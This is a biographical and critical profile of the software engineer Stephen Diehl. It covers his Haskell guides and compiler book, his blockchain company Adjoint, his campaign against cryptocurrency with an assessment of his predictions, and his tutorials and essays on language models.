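# Stephen Diehl: Haskell Writer, Software Engineer and Critic of Cryptocurrency and the AI Industry

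## Engineering career and Haskell writing

Stephen Diehl is an American software engineer and writer based in London. Since about 2012, Diehl has written about functional programming, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence (AI). Programmers know Diehl mostly for a free guide to the programming language Haskell, while a wider public knows Diehl for opposing cryptocurrency. Diehl's essays on AI, which began in 2023, cover language models and predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A language model is an AI system that is trained to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and act as an agent. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

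### Blaze

In 2012 Diehl worked for Continuum Analytics, which made numerical software for the Python programming language. The company was planning a successor to NumPy, the library that most numerical work in Python uses to handle arrays (grids of numbers in any number of dimensions). Diehl introduced the successor that October in the slides for a talk, *Blaze* (2012).

NumPy keeps an array in one block of memory and finds each entry by arithmetic. In a two-by-two grid of four-byte integers, moving down one row means skipping 8 bytes and moving across one column means skipping 4, so the entry in row *i* and column *j*, counting from zero, starts 8*i* + 4*j* bytes into the block. This is very fast, but it also explains most of the complaints on Diehl's list: NumPy could not handle an array larger than the machine's memory or one spread over several machines, could not resize an array in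 place, and worked poorly with missing values and mixed data types.

In his slides, Diehl proposed a "datashape" as a solution. NumPy describes an array's dimensions and the type of its entries separately. A datashape combines them in one expression, written in a small language that can also describe data NumPy could not. In one of his examples, a disk holds N folders, each with M colour images of 800 by 600 pixels. The datashape is `N, M, 800, 600, RGBA`, where RGBA is a record of four numbers for each pixel. The images remain separate files on the disk, but the programmer works with them as if they were a single five-part array. Another example, `200, 300, Either(int32, na)`, describes a grid in which each entry is either an integer or missing.

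The address arithmetic also has to change. Blaze would replace 8*i* + 4*j* with a function that takes the datashape and the index and locates the value in memory, in a file or in a stream of incoming data. NumPy's multiply-and-add rule would remain as the special case for ordinary memory. Blaze would also delay calculation. Writing `x = a + b` would only add a node to a graph of pending operations, and the arithmetic would run when somebody asked for the result. By then, the software would have enough information about the whole job to avoid needless passes over the data.

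Diehl called all this a work in progress and said the syntax was not final. A team designed it, and the slides list six people, starting with Travis Oliphant, who created NumPy.

### Functional programming and the free guide

Diehl listed Haskell as one of the inspirations for Blaze, and most of Diehl's public writing over the next four years was about the language. Haskell belongs to functional programming, a style that builds software from functions that return results without changing hidden state. In *Write You a Haskell*, an online book from 2015, Diehl uses substitution to explain the appeal. If *f*(*x*) equals *a*, then *g*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*)) equals *g*(*a*, *a*), as in algebra, and a reader can swap one for the other anywhere. But if a function adds 3 to a stored number and then returns 42, calling it twice raises the stored number by 6, while calling it once and reusing the 42 raises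 it by only 3. The swap changes what the program does, so anyone reading the code has to keep track of when each call happens.

Haskell is a functional language whose type system lets the compiler reject many faulty programs before they run. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and a type is a kind of value, such as a number, a piece of text or a truth value. Diehl's example is the expression `True && "false"`, which tests whether two values are both true. The quotation marks make the second value a piece of text, so the test makes no sense. Python accepts a program containing the equivalent line and fails only when it reaches that line, which may be months later if the line rarely runs. Haskell's compiler reports that it expected a truth value and found text, and it won't produce a runnable program until someone fixes the error. Static types, Diehl wrote,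 "let you be dumb", because the machine does checking that programmers would otherwise do in their heads.

Around 2012, Haskell had books for beginners but little for readers who had finished them. In *Sunsetting "What I Wish I Knew"*, Diehl recalled drafting a guide on a whim in a Harvard Square coffee shop. The draft was a list of things Diehl wished somebody had explained, and it became the slides for a user-group talk. The slides spread, and in 2014 Diehl rewrote them as version 2.0, a reference for intermediate programmers on topics that other sources covered poorly. Hasnain (2014), an early reader, finished the new version in 75 minutes but expected to need "about 75 years to fully understand" it. Oregon State University's *Haskell resources* page lists the guide as intermediate reading, after the beginners' books.

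By the edition of 16 February 2020, the list had become a book. The printed *What I Wish I Knew When Learning Haskell* (2020) has 478 pages and goes from monads, which Haskell programmers use to sequence steps such as reading a file, through databases, cryptography and concurrency to category theory and compiler internals. Diehl gave it away online and sold the paper copy at cost. His licence for 2013 to 2017 put the whole work in the public domain. The later licence, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' entry for the guide, keeps the example code in the public domain but lets others redistribute the text only in full and forbids them to re-author it.

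Diehl had already announced an end to the project before the 2020 edition. The undated *Sunsetting* post puts the first draft "almost six years" in the past, which suggests the post dates from about 2018, and calls version 2.3 probably the last. In it, Diehl compared Haskell to nuclear fusion, which could change the world but is always 10 to 15 years from widespread use and needs a lot of time and money before it pays for itself. Documentation was meant to help by attracting learners, which would lead more companies to use Haskell and pay people to improve it. Diehl considered the guide a success on those terms, citing hundreds of emails from readers, but stopped because maintaining unofficial documentation for a growing language no longer seemed a good use of a finite number of days.

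### Building a compiler, and using Haskell for a living

*Write You a Haskell* was a more ambitious project. Diehl had published a short tutorial on building a small language in Haskell in 2014, and the response encouraged him to write a bigger one. In the abstract, reproduced by jbgreer (2019) in *Manuscript of Interest*, he complains that existing books treat the theory of languages at length but skip the engineering. He proposed to build a working toy version of Haskell, called Fun, from scratch.

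The introduction follows one line, `let f x = x + 1`, through the whole process. The compiler first splits the text into tokens (`let`, `f`, `x` and so on), then assembles them into a tree that records what applies to what. Next it works out the types, although the programmer has stated none. The type of `x` starts as an unknown, *a*. Addition takes an integer and returns a function that takes a second integer, written Int → (Int → Int) in Haskell. Because addition is applied to `x`, *a* must be Int, and the result is a function of type Int → Int. Applying that function to 1 gives an Int. So `f` turns integers into integers, and the compiler can reject any later line that passes it text. The compiler then rewrites the tree in simpler forms until it reaches machine instructions, one of which adds 1 to a number held in the processor.

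In the abstract, Diehl promised lazy evaluation, a runtime and several optimisation passes, but never finished the book on that scale. The contents of the January 2015 draft run to page 191 and end at a heading for code generation, with only a list of resources under it. The chapters on parsing and type inference are complete and include source code. Diehl returned to compilers in 2025 with *Typechecker Zoo* and a tutorial series on compiling machine learning programs.

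While the guide and the book deal with the difficulties of learning Haskell, Diehl's February 2016 essay *The Joy and Agony of Haskell in Production* describes what happened when people who already knew the language tried to earn a living with it. Diehl writes that Haskell code tends to be more reliable and faster than the alternatives, and easier to change later or combine with a colleague's work. An intern who had mostly written Java became productive in two weeks. He attributes part of the code's quality to the programmers, because a language this obscure attracts people who would write above-average code in any language.

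Diehl's complaints are longer and more specific. He calls the documentation "abysmal" and says a company should budget hours for working out what a library does from its test files. Records, the ordinary way to group fields such as a user's name and password, cause continual pain. Haskell has several types for text, and programmers constantly have to convert between them. Anyone who needs to connect to a common business system such as Microsoft SQL Server may have to write the library themselves. No two teams agree on style. Few people maintain the libraries, so a company that relies on one must be ready to take it over. Diehl guessed that only 70 to 100 people in the United States worked on Haskell full time.

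That number was an estimate from personal acquaintance and is now ten years old. In 2026 the Haskell project's blog began a series on industrial use. Duncan (2026), in *A Couple Million Lines of Haskell*, writes about the financial technology company Mercury. Miller (2026), in *Enterprise Haskell at H-E-B*, writes about the largest privately held company in Texas, a retailer that had run on mainframes for decades. Two companies do not amount to widespread use, but they suggest that the fusion comparison was too pessimistic about whether large firms would ever rely on the language.

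### Smart contracts and a bug worth 10 units

Later in 2016, *Why Haskellers should be interested in 'Smart Contracts'* told Haskell programmers that their habits were suddenly worth money in that field. A smart contract is a program stored on a shared ledger that moves assets or changes records when called. Diehl thought Ethereum was the only platform then available that really worked, and that some of the others were probably vaporware. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record of transactions that anyone may join and add to, usually by paying in the blockchain's own tradable token, in this case ether. Diehl had little patience for the politics around it, but expressed an interest in the technology "independent of the currency component".

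Diehl was alarmed by Solidity, the language in which people wrote Ethereum's contracts. The essay includes a contract of about twenty lines that works like a small bank. It keeps a table of balances, accepts deposits, and lets depositors withdraw. Diehl had shown it to a room of veteran programmers who design databases and operating systems and walked them through it, but none of them found the bug.

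The bug is that the withdrawal function looks up the caller's balance and sends that amount before setting the balance to zero. On Ethereum, the caller may be a program, which can run when it receives money. So the attacker writes one that responds to a payment by requesting another withdrawal. Suppose the attacker has deposited 10 units in a contract that also holds other people's deposits.

| What happens | Recorded balance | Paid out so far |
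|---|---|---|
| The attacker asks to withdraw, and the contract looks up the balance | 10 | 0 |
| The contract sends 10, which starts the attacker's program | 10 | 10 |
| The program asks to withdraw again, and the contract looks up the same balance | 10 | 10 |
| The contract sends 10 more, and this time the program does nothing | 10 | 20 |
| Both withdrawals finish, and each sets the balance to zero | 0 | 20 |

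The attacker puts in 10 and takes out 20, including 10 that belonged to somebody else. Diehl's attacking program calls back once. A program that called back *k* times would collect 10(*k* + 1), within the limits of the contract's balance and Ethereum's cap on nested calls, which Diehl gives as 1,023.

An attacker had just used the same class of bug to steal from The DAO, an Ethereum contract meant to pool investors' money and act as a venture fund without a manager. Diehl had first heard of it from a friend in venture capital who was excited by the idea. The attack came two weeks after a *New York Times* article on the fund's weaknesses. Diehl stressed that Ethereum had behaved exactly as specified. He blamed the contract and, ultimately, the language, which made such contracts too hard to reason about.

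Setting the balance to zero before paying out prevents the attack, in Solidity or any other language. But as Diehl's room of veterans shows, the fix is easy only once someone has seen the problem, and it is dangerous to discover it in a contract that already holds money. Diehl wanted languages that make the bad state impossible to write, and tools that check a program's behaviour before it runs. Haskell had a tradition of both. Its QuickCheck library tests a stated property against large numbers of random inputs, and a property like "nobody withdraws more than they deposited" would have exposed this bug.

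The remedy requires more than the type checking in the `True && "false"` example, though, because every line of the faulty withdrawal has the right type. If a programmer copied it into the part of Haskell that allows stored values to change, the compiler would accept it, bug included. The functional style itself would help if the contract language enforced it. A withdrawal would then be a function that takes the old balances and returns the new ones along with an instruction to pay. The ledger would record the new balances before making the payment, so the attacker could not call the contract again before the balances changed. *Functional Blockchain Contracts*, a draft paper published by the blockchain company IOG, similarly links many Ethereum exploits to state that several programs can change.

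Even that would not catch everything, as Diehl's own listing shows. The function for sending a balance to another user replaces the recipient's balance when it should add to it. If a user sends 10 units to someone who already has 5, the recipient ends up with 10 and 5 units are lost. The essay does not mention this. The types are correct, and a purely functional version could contain the same mistake, so only an explicit check, such as one that a transfer leaves the total unchanged, would find it. If anything, this strengthens Diehl's case for verification and makes it less likely that a better language would be enough.

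### Adjoint and Uplink

Diehl was by then building such a language commercially as chief technology officer of Adjoint, a company founded in Boston in 2016 that sold smart contracts to financial institutions. That year, the accounting firm Ernst & Young picked Adjoint for a start-up programme in London. The Blockchain, a trade news site, then quoted Diehl on using Haskell and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) to make contracts "correct by construction". The team moved to London for six weeks. Adjoint (2016) reported that it had built a system for settling energy trades made privately between two parties, demonstrated it live, and won the audience's vote for most investable start-up.

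Diehl was Adjoint's chief technology officer, but it is unclear whether he was also a co-founder. Business directories such as Employbl's *Adjoint* entry list him as one of three founders, while Adjoint's own announcements do not support this. *Blockchain Startup Adjoint Announces First Close of One Million Dollar Pre-Seed Round*, which covers the company's first $1.05 million of investment, names Havell Rodrigues, the chief executive, and Darren Tseng, who ran product, as co-founders, but not Diehl.

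The main product was Uplink, a permissioned ledger, which is a shared transaction record that only approved institutions may run and write to. According to Adjoint's *Uplink* documentation, members connect over a private network, and a settings file lists the addresses of the computers that may create new blocks of transactions. A computer without a matching secret key can join but cannot create blocks. Members sign every transaction, nobody can delete one, and no miners compete for a token as they did on Ethereum in 2016. Contracts ran in Adjoint's own Financial Core Language, which the company described as built on a verified core. Uplink thus applied the 2016 essay's remedy in a product that had no public access and no coin.

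Adjoint released Uplink as open source after about a year's work. In Finextra's announcement, *Adjoint joins open source blockchain movement*, Diehl looked forward to "provably safe contracts" beyond what earlier tools allowed. Adjoint then formed partnerships with SoftServe (2018), a consulting company, and later with the Indian technology firm Tech Mahindra, which SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that September. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, lists a treasury system that financial institutions used to settle payments between their own divisions. Adjoint therefore had customers, but more for internal bookkeeping than for the trading between rival firms that it had set out to serve.

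Diehl stayed in financial software. In a 2022 interview, Rational Reminder's *Understanding Crypto 5*, Diehl mentioned working on market infrastructure and payments, without naming an employer. By then Diehl had turned against cryptoassets, the tokens traded on public blockchains, and had made the case against them in *Popping the Crypto Bubble* (2022), which Tseng helped to write. More surprisingly, given Adjoint, Diehl had also turned against permissioned ledgers. Diehl told the interviewers that these were slower and harder to use than an ordinary database copied to each participant, and in most cases a solution looking for a problem. El Cronista's profile from later that year, *Por que las criptomonedas son una estafa y un casino*, gives the engineering argument. If three banks want to share data, they can keep three databases automatically synchronized, or they can all use one. Diehl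 had worked on several projects of the first kind and found each time that thirty-year-old software would have done the job more simply.

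## The case against cryptocurrency

Diehl's turn against cryptoassets was fairly consistent with an earlier career building ledgers. The 2016 essay on smart contracts had already separated the database from the currency, and Adjoint's ledger had no coin. In May 2021, while still Adjoint's chief technical officer, Diehl told the New Money Review podcast, in the episode *A cryptocurrency sceptic speaks out* (2021), that cryptocurrency was an internet lottery that mainly enriches insiders. Diehl later concluded that the database wasn't worth much either, which did contradict the earlier work.

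Diehl's objections to cryptocurrency as money came mostly from economics. In 2022, Diehl told Rational Reminder about being undecided on Bitcoin and Ethereum until a friend arranged an evening with economists at the London School of Economics. Diehl knew the software but little monetary theory. The economists explained how central banks work and what people need from money, and the group left convinced that Bitcoin could never work as money. An April 2024 copy of Diehl's blog index lists one essay on cryptocurrency from 2019, against Facebook's planned currency Libra, and then 19 from 2021. Ten of those 19 are from the last two months of the year, near the peak of the cryptocurrency boom.

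Diehl's posts on Twitter reached a wider audience. *wagmi*, a newsletter post subtitled "Why Stephen Diehl is Wrong", called Diehl the "standard bearer" of the sceptics and cited a tweet with 50,000 likes. Diehl also received death threats, according to a *Financial Times* interview that El Cronista published in Spanish.

### Money with a fixed supply

Diehl's best-known statement of the argument is *The Case Against Crypto*, which Diehl dates to 31 December 2021 and has since updated. It argues that people need money to hold a steady value against ordinary goods, so somebody has to expand the supply when demand rises and shrink it when demand falls, as central banks do. Bitcoin's software caps the supply at 21 million coins regardless of demand, so changes in demand change the price instead. That makes lending almost impossible. A plumber who borrows one bitcoin worth $20,000 to buy a van,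 and has to repay it when it is worth $60,000, owes three times as much in dollars, the currency the plumber's customers pay in.

A state also creates demand for its currency by collecting taxes in it. In the *Financial Times* interview, Diehl said that cryptoassets have no such minimum level of demand, unless one counts money laundering and crime. Diehl thinks Americans have already tried private money. Between 1837 and 1863, hundreds of banks issued their own notes, and a dollar from one bank might be worth only 60 cents in notes from another. Shopkeepers had to price goods in one bank's notes, accept another's and give change in a third's.

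Much of this criticism doesn't apply to stablecoins. A stablecoin is a token that a company promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar, and backs with cash and short-term debt. The supply grows when customers pay in and shrinks when they redeem, so the argument about fixed supply isn't relevant to them. Someone in Lagos or Buenos Aires whose currency is collapsing can hold stablecoins on a phone. In a Hacker News discussion of *Crypto in 2026*, a commenter who had been "deep into crypto for years" dismissed nearly everything else in the industry as scams and gambling but defended this use.

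In *The Asbestos Doctrine* (June 2025), Diehl accepted that it is rational for a family in Buenos Aires to flee the peso, but argued that if everyone does so, the country loses control of its money and comes to depend on a private company abroad. In *Crypto in 2026*, Diehl was more critical of the individual saver's choice, arguing that the saver holds a claim on an offshore issuer with opaque reserves, and that people in such countries already had other ways to get dollars, including cash, relatives abroad and remittance firms.

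The second answer is weaker. Cash can be stolen and remittance firms charge fees, and Diehl does not compare those costs with the stablecoin's. The first answer raises a serious problem for central banks, but it applies equally to the paper dollars that Argentines have hoarded for decades. Diehl objects to Bitcoin because it fails as money, but to stablecoins because they may work well enough to cause trouble.

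### Where the winnings come from

Diehl's next premise is that cryptoassets produce no income. A share can pay dividends out of a company's sales, and a house can earn rent. A bitcoin earns nothing, so anyone who sells at a profit is paid by a later buyer, whom economists call the "greater fool". Exchanges also charge fees, and miners, who run the computers that confirm transactions, have to sell coins to pay for electricity, so Diehl concludes that the game is negative-sum, meaning that investors as a group get back less than they put in.

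Suppose ten buyers pay in 100 each, and miners and exchanges take 50, leaving 950 to withdraw. If the first seller gets out with 300, the other nine are left with 650, or about 72 each. Diehl writes that every winner guarantees multiple losers, but that does not follow, because nine buyers could leave with 101 each and the tenth with 41. It is certain only that the buyers as a group get back less than they paid.

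This also doesn't explain when the buying stops. For that, *Popping the Crypto Bubble*, which Diehl co-wrote, uses the economic concept of a rational bubble, in a passage quoted in Current Affairs' *The Entirely Predictable Collapse of FTX Exposes the Failures of Regulators* (2022). Suppose buyers could earn 5% a year elsewhere and see a 20% chance each year that the token becomes worthless. To make the gamble worthwhile on average, the price has to grow by about 31% (a factor of 1.05/0.8) in every year the token survives. After ten such years, it would be 15 times as high. A price like that needs more and more new money to support it, and the book calls the result an "economic black hole".

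The obvious counterexample is gold, which pays no income either. Diehl replied in 2026 that gold has industrial uses and a monetary role thousands of years old. But industry buys less than a tenth of the gold sold each year, and a monetary role largely means that people expect others to want the asset. Bitcoin's holders are betting on the same expectation, with a far shorter record. I think the two therefore differ only in degree, which is not enough to show that bitcoin must go to zero.

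The bubble calculation also assumes that holders want nothing from a token except a higher price. People keep banknotes that pay no interest because banknotes are useful. If some people hold bitcoin because no government can easily freeze it, they don't need its price to rise 31% a year to keep holding it. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether the technology has any use.

### What a database cannot do

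Diehl argues in *The Handwavy Technobabble Nothingburger* (November 2021) that a central database can do anything a blockchain does, and do it better, "except crime". Bitcoin uses electricity to run a lottery among strangers so that no single party controls the record. Companies rarely need this because they know their partners, sign contracts with them and can take them to court. A bank or card company keeps one list to stop people from spending the same money twice, and it can reverse fraudulent payments. By Diehl's figure, Bitcoin handles about seven transactions a second, enough for a small business.

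When Rational Reminder asked for the best argument for cryptocurrency, Diehl cited a dissident who has to escape an authoritarian state with some savings. He weighed perhaps 20 or 30 such dissidents against 100,000 people who lose everything to fraud, though these numbers were rhetorical. A better point was that even censorship-resistant money has to be spent somewhere. Donors to the Canadian truckers' protest of 2022 could send bitcoin without a bank's permission, but the government blocked its conversion into Canadian dollars.

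By 2026 Diehl was calling dissidents' use of cryptocurrency a "genuine good", while adding that the industry "invokes the dissident and sells to the freshman". His criticism of the industry's marketing is fair. But by accepting the dissident's case, he gives up the universal claim about databases, because a trusted operator doesn't help someone whose government controls the operator.

*The Token Disconnect* (dated November 2021 in the older index and January 2022 on the current site) explains why professional investors paid for a technology that Diehl thinks has few uses. American law largely reserves stakes in young private companies for wealthy or professional investors, who may wait a decade before they can sell to the public on a stock exchange. If a start-up issues tokens, its backers can sell them to the public almost at once, without a prospectus, even if the company has no revenue.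 Diehl considers this financial innovation the only real one in crypto.

This explains venture capital's enthusiasm better than it explains Bitcoin, which started without a company or venture investors. Diehl's legal argument is also weaker for Bitcoin. *The Case Against Crypto* classes all cryptoassets as unregistered securities, but American courts ask, among other things, whether buyers expect to profit from somebody else's efforts. A token that funds a start-up often meets that description, but Bitcoin fits it badly, partly because, as Diehl himself observes, no company stands behind it. Gary Gensler, who led the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2021 to 2025 and whom Diehl praised for taking on the industry, treated bitcoin as a commodity.

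### Harm to people who never bought any

In *The Public Policy Case for Banning Crypto*, Diehl responds to the objection that, even if these criticisms are right, people are usually free to waste their own money. He accepts the underlying principle that the law should restrict people only to prevent harm to others, then lists such harms: money laundering, tax evasion, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, carbon emissions, and crashes that could spread to ordinary banks. Diehl's site dates the essay to June 2022, although the site's April 2024 index does not include it. He had already called for a ban in March 2021, in *The Political Case for a Blanket Cryptocurrency Ban*.

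*The Case Against Crypto in 2025* (Diehl, 2025) cites FBI figures showing $9.3 billion of reported losses involving cryptocurrency in 2024, up 66% from the year before, including $2.8 billion lost by people over 60. The liberty objection doesn't cover fraud victims, because they did not agree to the risk. Without cryptocurrency, though, some of the thieves would have used bank transfers or gift cards. The environmental complaint has become narrower. Bitcoin still uses mining, but in September 2022 Ethereum replaced it with a system in which people lock up tokens for the right to confirm transactions, and Ethereum's electricity use fell by more than 99%. Diehl had already told Rational Reminder that this method avoids the environmental harm, but objected that it gives control to the richest holders.

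### The campaign of 2022

On 1 June 2022, Diehl and 25 other technologists and academics published the *Letter in Support of Responsible Fintech Policy* (2022), addressed to the leaders of the US Congress and of four committees. Silicon Republic's *Tech experts seek to burst crypto bubble with scathing letter* (2022) reported the original 26 signatures. The signatories included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the software engineer Grady Booch and Molly White, who catalogues crypto failures. Diehl wrote in *Countering the Crypto Lobby* that a Union of Concerned Scientists letter on climate change had inspired it. The organisers then invited other technologists to sign, and the published version gives a total of 1,500 signatures. Eight days after the launch, Diehl put the total at 1,700 in *Congressional Letter Campaign*.

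The signatories asked Congress to treat the industry's claims sceptically and to refuse it a "regulatory safe haven". They proposed no particular law because, Diehl explained, software engineers are not experts on banking regulation. They also wrote that blockchains cannot and never will allow anyone to reverse a transaction. Ethereum's users had done so in 2016, when most of them adopted new software that returned the money stolen from The DAO. They were responding to a collective emergency, however, and an ordinary victim of fraud cannot count on the same remedy. In the Bitcoin Magazine article *In Support Of Responsibly Assessing Bitcoin And Fintech*, L33tz replied that the letter gave a "worrisome picture of the state of engineering expertise".

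Diehl and his colleagues Jan Akalin and Darren Tseng published *Popping the Crypto Bubble* on 15 June. The 308-page book places crypto in a history of manias from Dutch tulips to Beanie Babies. In *Book Review* (2023), a blogger who had also been labelled a crypto critic ranked it last among eight reviewed blockchain books and complained of poor editing.

In September 2022, Diehl, Tseng and Martin Walker held the Crypto Policy Symposium in London and online. Walker told the Inquirer that the industry funded the other crypto conferences (*Cryptocurrency skeptics look to bend the ear of regulators*, 2022). In *Crypto Policy Symposium 2022 videos are up* (2022), Gerard guessed that 1,000 to 2,000 people watched, and reported that the organisers were starting an American advocacy group, the Center for Emerging Technology Policy.

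Two months later FTX collapsed. It was one of the largest exchanges, the businesses through which most people buy tokens. It had passed customers' deposits to an affiliated hedge fund that gambled with them. Diehl was suddenly in demand. In the *Financial Times* interview, Diehl compared the collapse to JPMorgan failing in 48 hours and called crypto the "commoditisation of populist anger, gambling and crime". Asked whether this might be another dot-com crash that a future Google would survive, Diehl replied that even Pets.com had delivered dog food.

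### Asbestos and the alternative of regulation

After FTX collapsed, Diehl told Current Affairs that Congress didn't need to pass a new law and that the SEC only needed to enforce existing ones. In January 2025 Diehl argued that strict enforcement of the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 would end most of the American crypto industry, and so would amount to a ban.

Diehl compares cryptoassets to asbestos. Builders liked asbestos because it was cheap, durable and fireproof, and they put it into schools and homes long before its dangers became undeniable. Removing it was then slow and expensive. Diehl fears that banks and pension funds will absorb cryptoassets in the same way. *Crypto is Financial Asbestos* calls for "comprehensive prohibition". Diehl's site dates that essay to December 2022, but the text mentions the failure of Signature Bank in March 2023, so that passage is not a forecast.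 *The Asbestos Doctrine* instead calls for containment, which would leave the code alone but cut the industry off from banks and stop stablecoin issuers from using US government debt as reserves.

Diehl supports containment with a "Regulatory Trilemma", in which a government can achieve any two of three goals but not all of them: keeping crypto open to everyone and beyond anyone's control, making it obey financial law, and protecting taxpayers from having to bail it out. But Diehl also says that the first two are incompatible, since nobody can force a truly decentralised network to check its users' identities, which makes this more of a dilemma. Diehl considers a fully compliant stablecoin to be just PayPal on a worse database. Containment is the remaining combination, an uncontrolled network that the state refuses to rescue.

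Naked Capitalism's *The Bitcoin Challenge* (2022) describes a regulatory approach that aims to reduce the risks while keeping any benefits by licensing and supervising the companies around the network. A regulator cannot change Bitcoin's code, but it can make an exchange keep customers' money separate from its own. Enforcing that rule would have dealt with the central abuse at FTX. *Banning Bitcoin is a bad idea* (Schnapper-Casteras, 2021) called prohibition "imprudent and short-sighted", and the Cato Institute warned against banning open-source software. Diehl answers the software objection well by pointing out that governments prosecute accounting fraud without banning spreadsheets.

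Diehl's main reply to the regulators is that official rules make the product look respectable, which draws in more money and makes a bailout more likely. The evidence so far is mixed. The US government did not rescue FTX, and its failure did not set off a general financial crisis. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC fell to 87 cents because its issuer had reserves at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. It recovered once the government guaranteed the bank's deposits, which Diehl calls a federal rescue of a stablecoin in substance. The guarantee did save the stablecoin, but the authorities were trying to stop a run on banks, and the trouble had spread from a bank to crypto, while Diehl usually warns of the reverse.

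By June 2026 Diehl's programme would have required stablecoin issuers to hold bank charters and market makers to register, and barred exchanges from listing tokens their executives held. Diehl also wanted sanctions that would destroy the worst offshore exchanges. Most of the industry would not survive, and Diehl wrote that this "is the point". Many regulators could support the individual rules but would disagree about whether an honest firm should be able to stay in business under them.

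### Stablecoins and political money

In January 2025 Diehl announced a step back from the campaign and offered "parting counsel" to whoever took it over, but soon returned to it. Diehl published *How Democrats Failed on Crypto* in April, an essay against stablecoins and another on Donald Trump's crypto ventures in May, and *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption* on 17 July, the day the House of Representatives passed the GENIUS Act. The act created a licensing system for stablecoins and requires issuers to hold reserves in assets such as cash and short-term government debt. Diehl had asked in June for a ban on using that debt as reserves.

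Diehl attributes the defeat to money. According to *Crypto in 2026*, the industry's Fairshake network raised more than $260 million for the 2024 elections and spent about $133 million on congressional races. That included over $10 million against Katie Porter, an industry critic who finished third in California's Senate primary. The advertisements almost never mentioned crypto. Diehl describes a loop in which the industry takes money from small investors, spends some of it on elections, and gets rules that let it take more. The spending is well documented, but Porter's loss alone does not show that the advertisements caused it, and Diehl does not estimate their effect.

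Trump's own token is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest. A website ranked holders as they bought, and the largest holders won a dinner with the president in May 2025. Diehl cites a Bloomberg analysis that found all but six of the top 25 wallets had used exchanges closed to American customers, which suggests that many buyers were foreign.

In the January 2025 essay, Diehl advised Democrats that their messaging against crypto "doesn't need to be strictly factual, it just needs to feel true", which should make readers more careful with Diehl's polemics. In *The Complete Argument Against Crypto* (April 2022), Diehl had demanded scientific scepticism from everyone who analyses technology.

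### The predictions by 2026

Early in 2022, Diehl told the Rational Reminder podcast that the cryptocurrency bubble would come to a "very violent, catastrophic end" and that small investors would suffer most. He was right, particularly about the exchanges. Within the year, the stablecoin Terra, the lender Celsius and the exchange FTX had collapsed, and many small investors had lost their savings.

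Bitcoin fell to about $16,000 after FTX failed, but it passed $100,000 in December 2024 and reached more than $120,000 in October 2025. Diehl's claim that every coin is on a "random walk to zero" describes thousands of forgotten tokens well, but it has been wrong about bitcoin, the largest coin, for as long as Diehl has been writing. In late 2022 Diehl also expected institutional money to leave once spectacular gains were no longer possible. The gains returned, and in January 2024 the SEC, still under Gensler, approved bitcoin funds that anyone can buy through an ordinary stockbroker. Diehl had told Current Affairs that Binance, FTX's larger rival, had all of FTX's red flags "and then some". Binance later took a $2 billion investment from an Abu Dhabi state fund, paid in a stablecoin from the Trump family's company.

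American law moved in the opposite direction from Diehl's proposals. After the GENIUS Act, the federal bank regulator granted or conditionally approved trust charters for a growing number of crypto firms. In May 2026 the president issued an executive order telling the regulator to speed up and asking the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to reconsider whether such firms should have access to its payment accounts. The SEC dropped cases it had brought under Gensler, so Diehl's claim that strict enforcement would end the industry was never fully tested.

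Diehl says he was right about one thing, that crypto would lead young people into gambling. His 2026 essay follows "Mike", a student who starts with a $10 joke token and ends up betting on Tibetan ping-pong at two in the morning. Mike is a composite, and Diehl gives no figures for how many people take that path.

Diehl's most consequential warning is about stablecoins. Their issuers now owe customers hundreds of billions of dollars, and the two largest hold more US government debt than most countries do. If all the customers of either issuer asked for their money at once, it would have to sell that debt quickly. Diehl compares this to March 2020, when investors rushed to withdraw from money market funds, which also promise a dollar on demand, and the Federal Reserve had to intervene. The comparison is reasonable, and the risk matters more now that stablecoins have become integrated into the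 financial system, as Diehl feared. The 2023 run on USDC lasted only days, and there has not yet been a run at today's scale to test whether the market could absorb the sales.

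## AI as a useful tool and an overvalued industry

Diehl thinks cryptocurrency has almost no legitimate use, but has never thought this about language models. In 2025 Diehl was using them for routine code, tricky logic problems and rewording documentation. *Posts tagged ai*, an index on Diehl's site, lists 38 posts from April 2023 to February 2026, about thirty of them technical.

One of Diehl's longest tutorials is *Introduction to Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (November 2024). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples to make it better at a particular job. By Diehl's figures, adjusting every parameter of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 160 to 192 gigabytes of memory, more than any single chip on the tutorial's price list has. The usual shortcut, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them.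 For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all, the correction is the product of a 4,096 by 8 grid and an 8 by 4,096 grid, which together hold only 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. Diehl put the cost of a day's work on a small model at about $72 for one rented high-end chip. The price was low partly because venture capital had funded a glut of rental companies, many of them "grossly unprofitable", and Diehl called it a good time to be a customer.

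Other tutorials cover lower-level code. A language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) against the others, so a text of 10,000 tokens can need 100 million scores. FlashAttention computes these scores in blocks and keeps running totals, which gives the same answer without storing all the scores. Diehl explained its code in *The FlashAttention CUDA Kernel Line by Line* (February 2025). That spring, Diehl followed it with a nine-part series on MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers that fit machine learning programs to specialised chips. In *MLIR introduction*, Diehl complains that people usually have to learn the subject from papers and mailing lists. MLIR's own documentation now links to the series under *External tutorials*.

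### A calculator for words

Diehl set out the limits of language models in *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart* (February 2024). A calculator does arithmetic without understanding numbers, and Diehl thinks a language model handles words the same way. Using the old philosophical definition of knowledge as justified true belief, Diehl argues that a model cannot know anything or tell true from false, because it has no beliefs and no concept of truth to justify them against. Diehl allows that some future design might be able to, but calls it self-deception to think that current models "just need more parameters".

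OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also called ChatGPT "a calculator for words", according to State of Digital Publishing. The comparison is poor because a calculator has a fixed set of uses and behaves predictably, as a passage posted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023) points out, and a chatbot lacks both qualities. Diehl later complained about this unpredictability.

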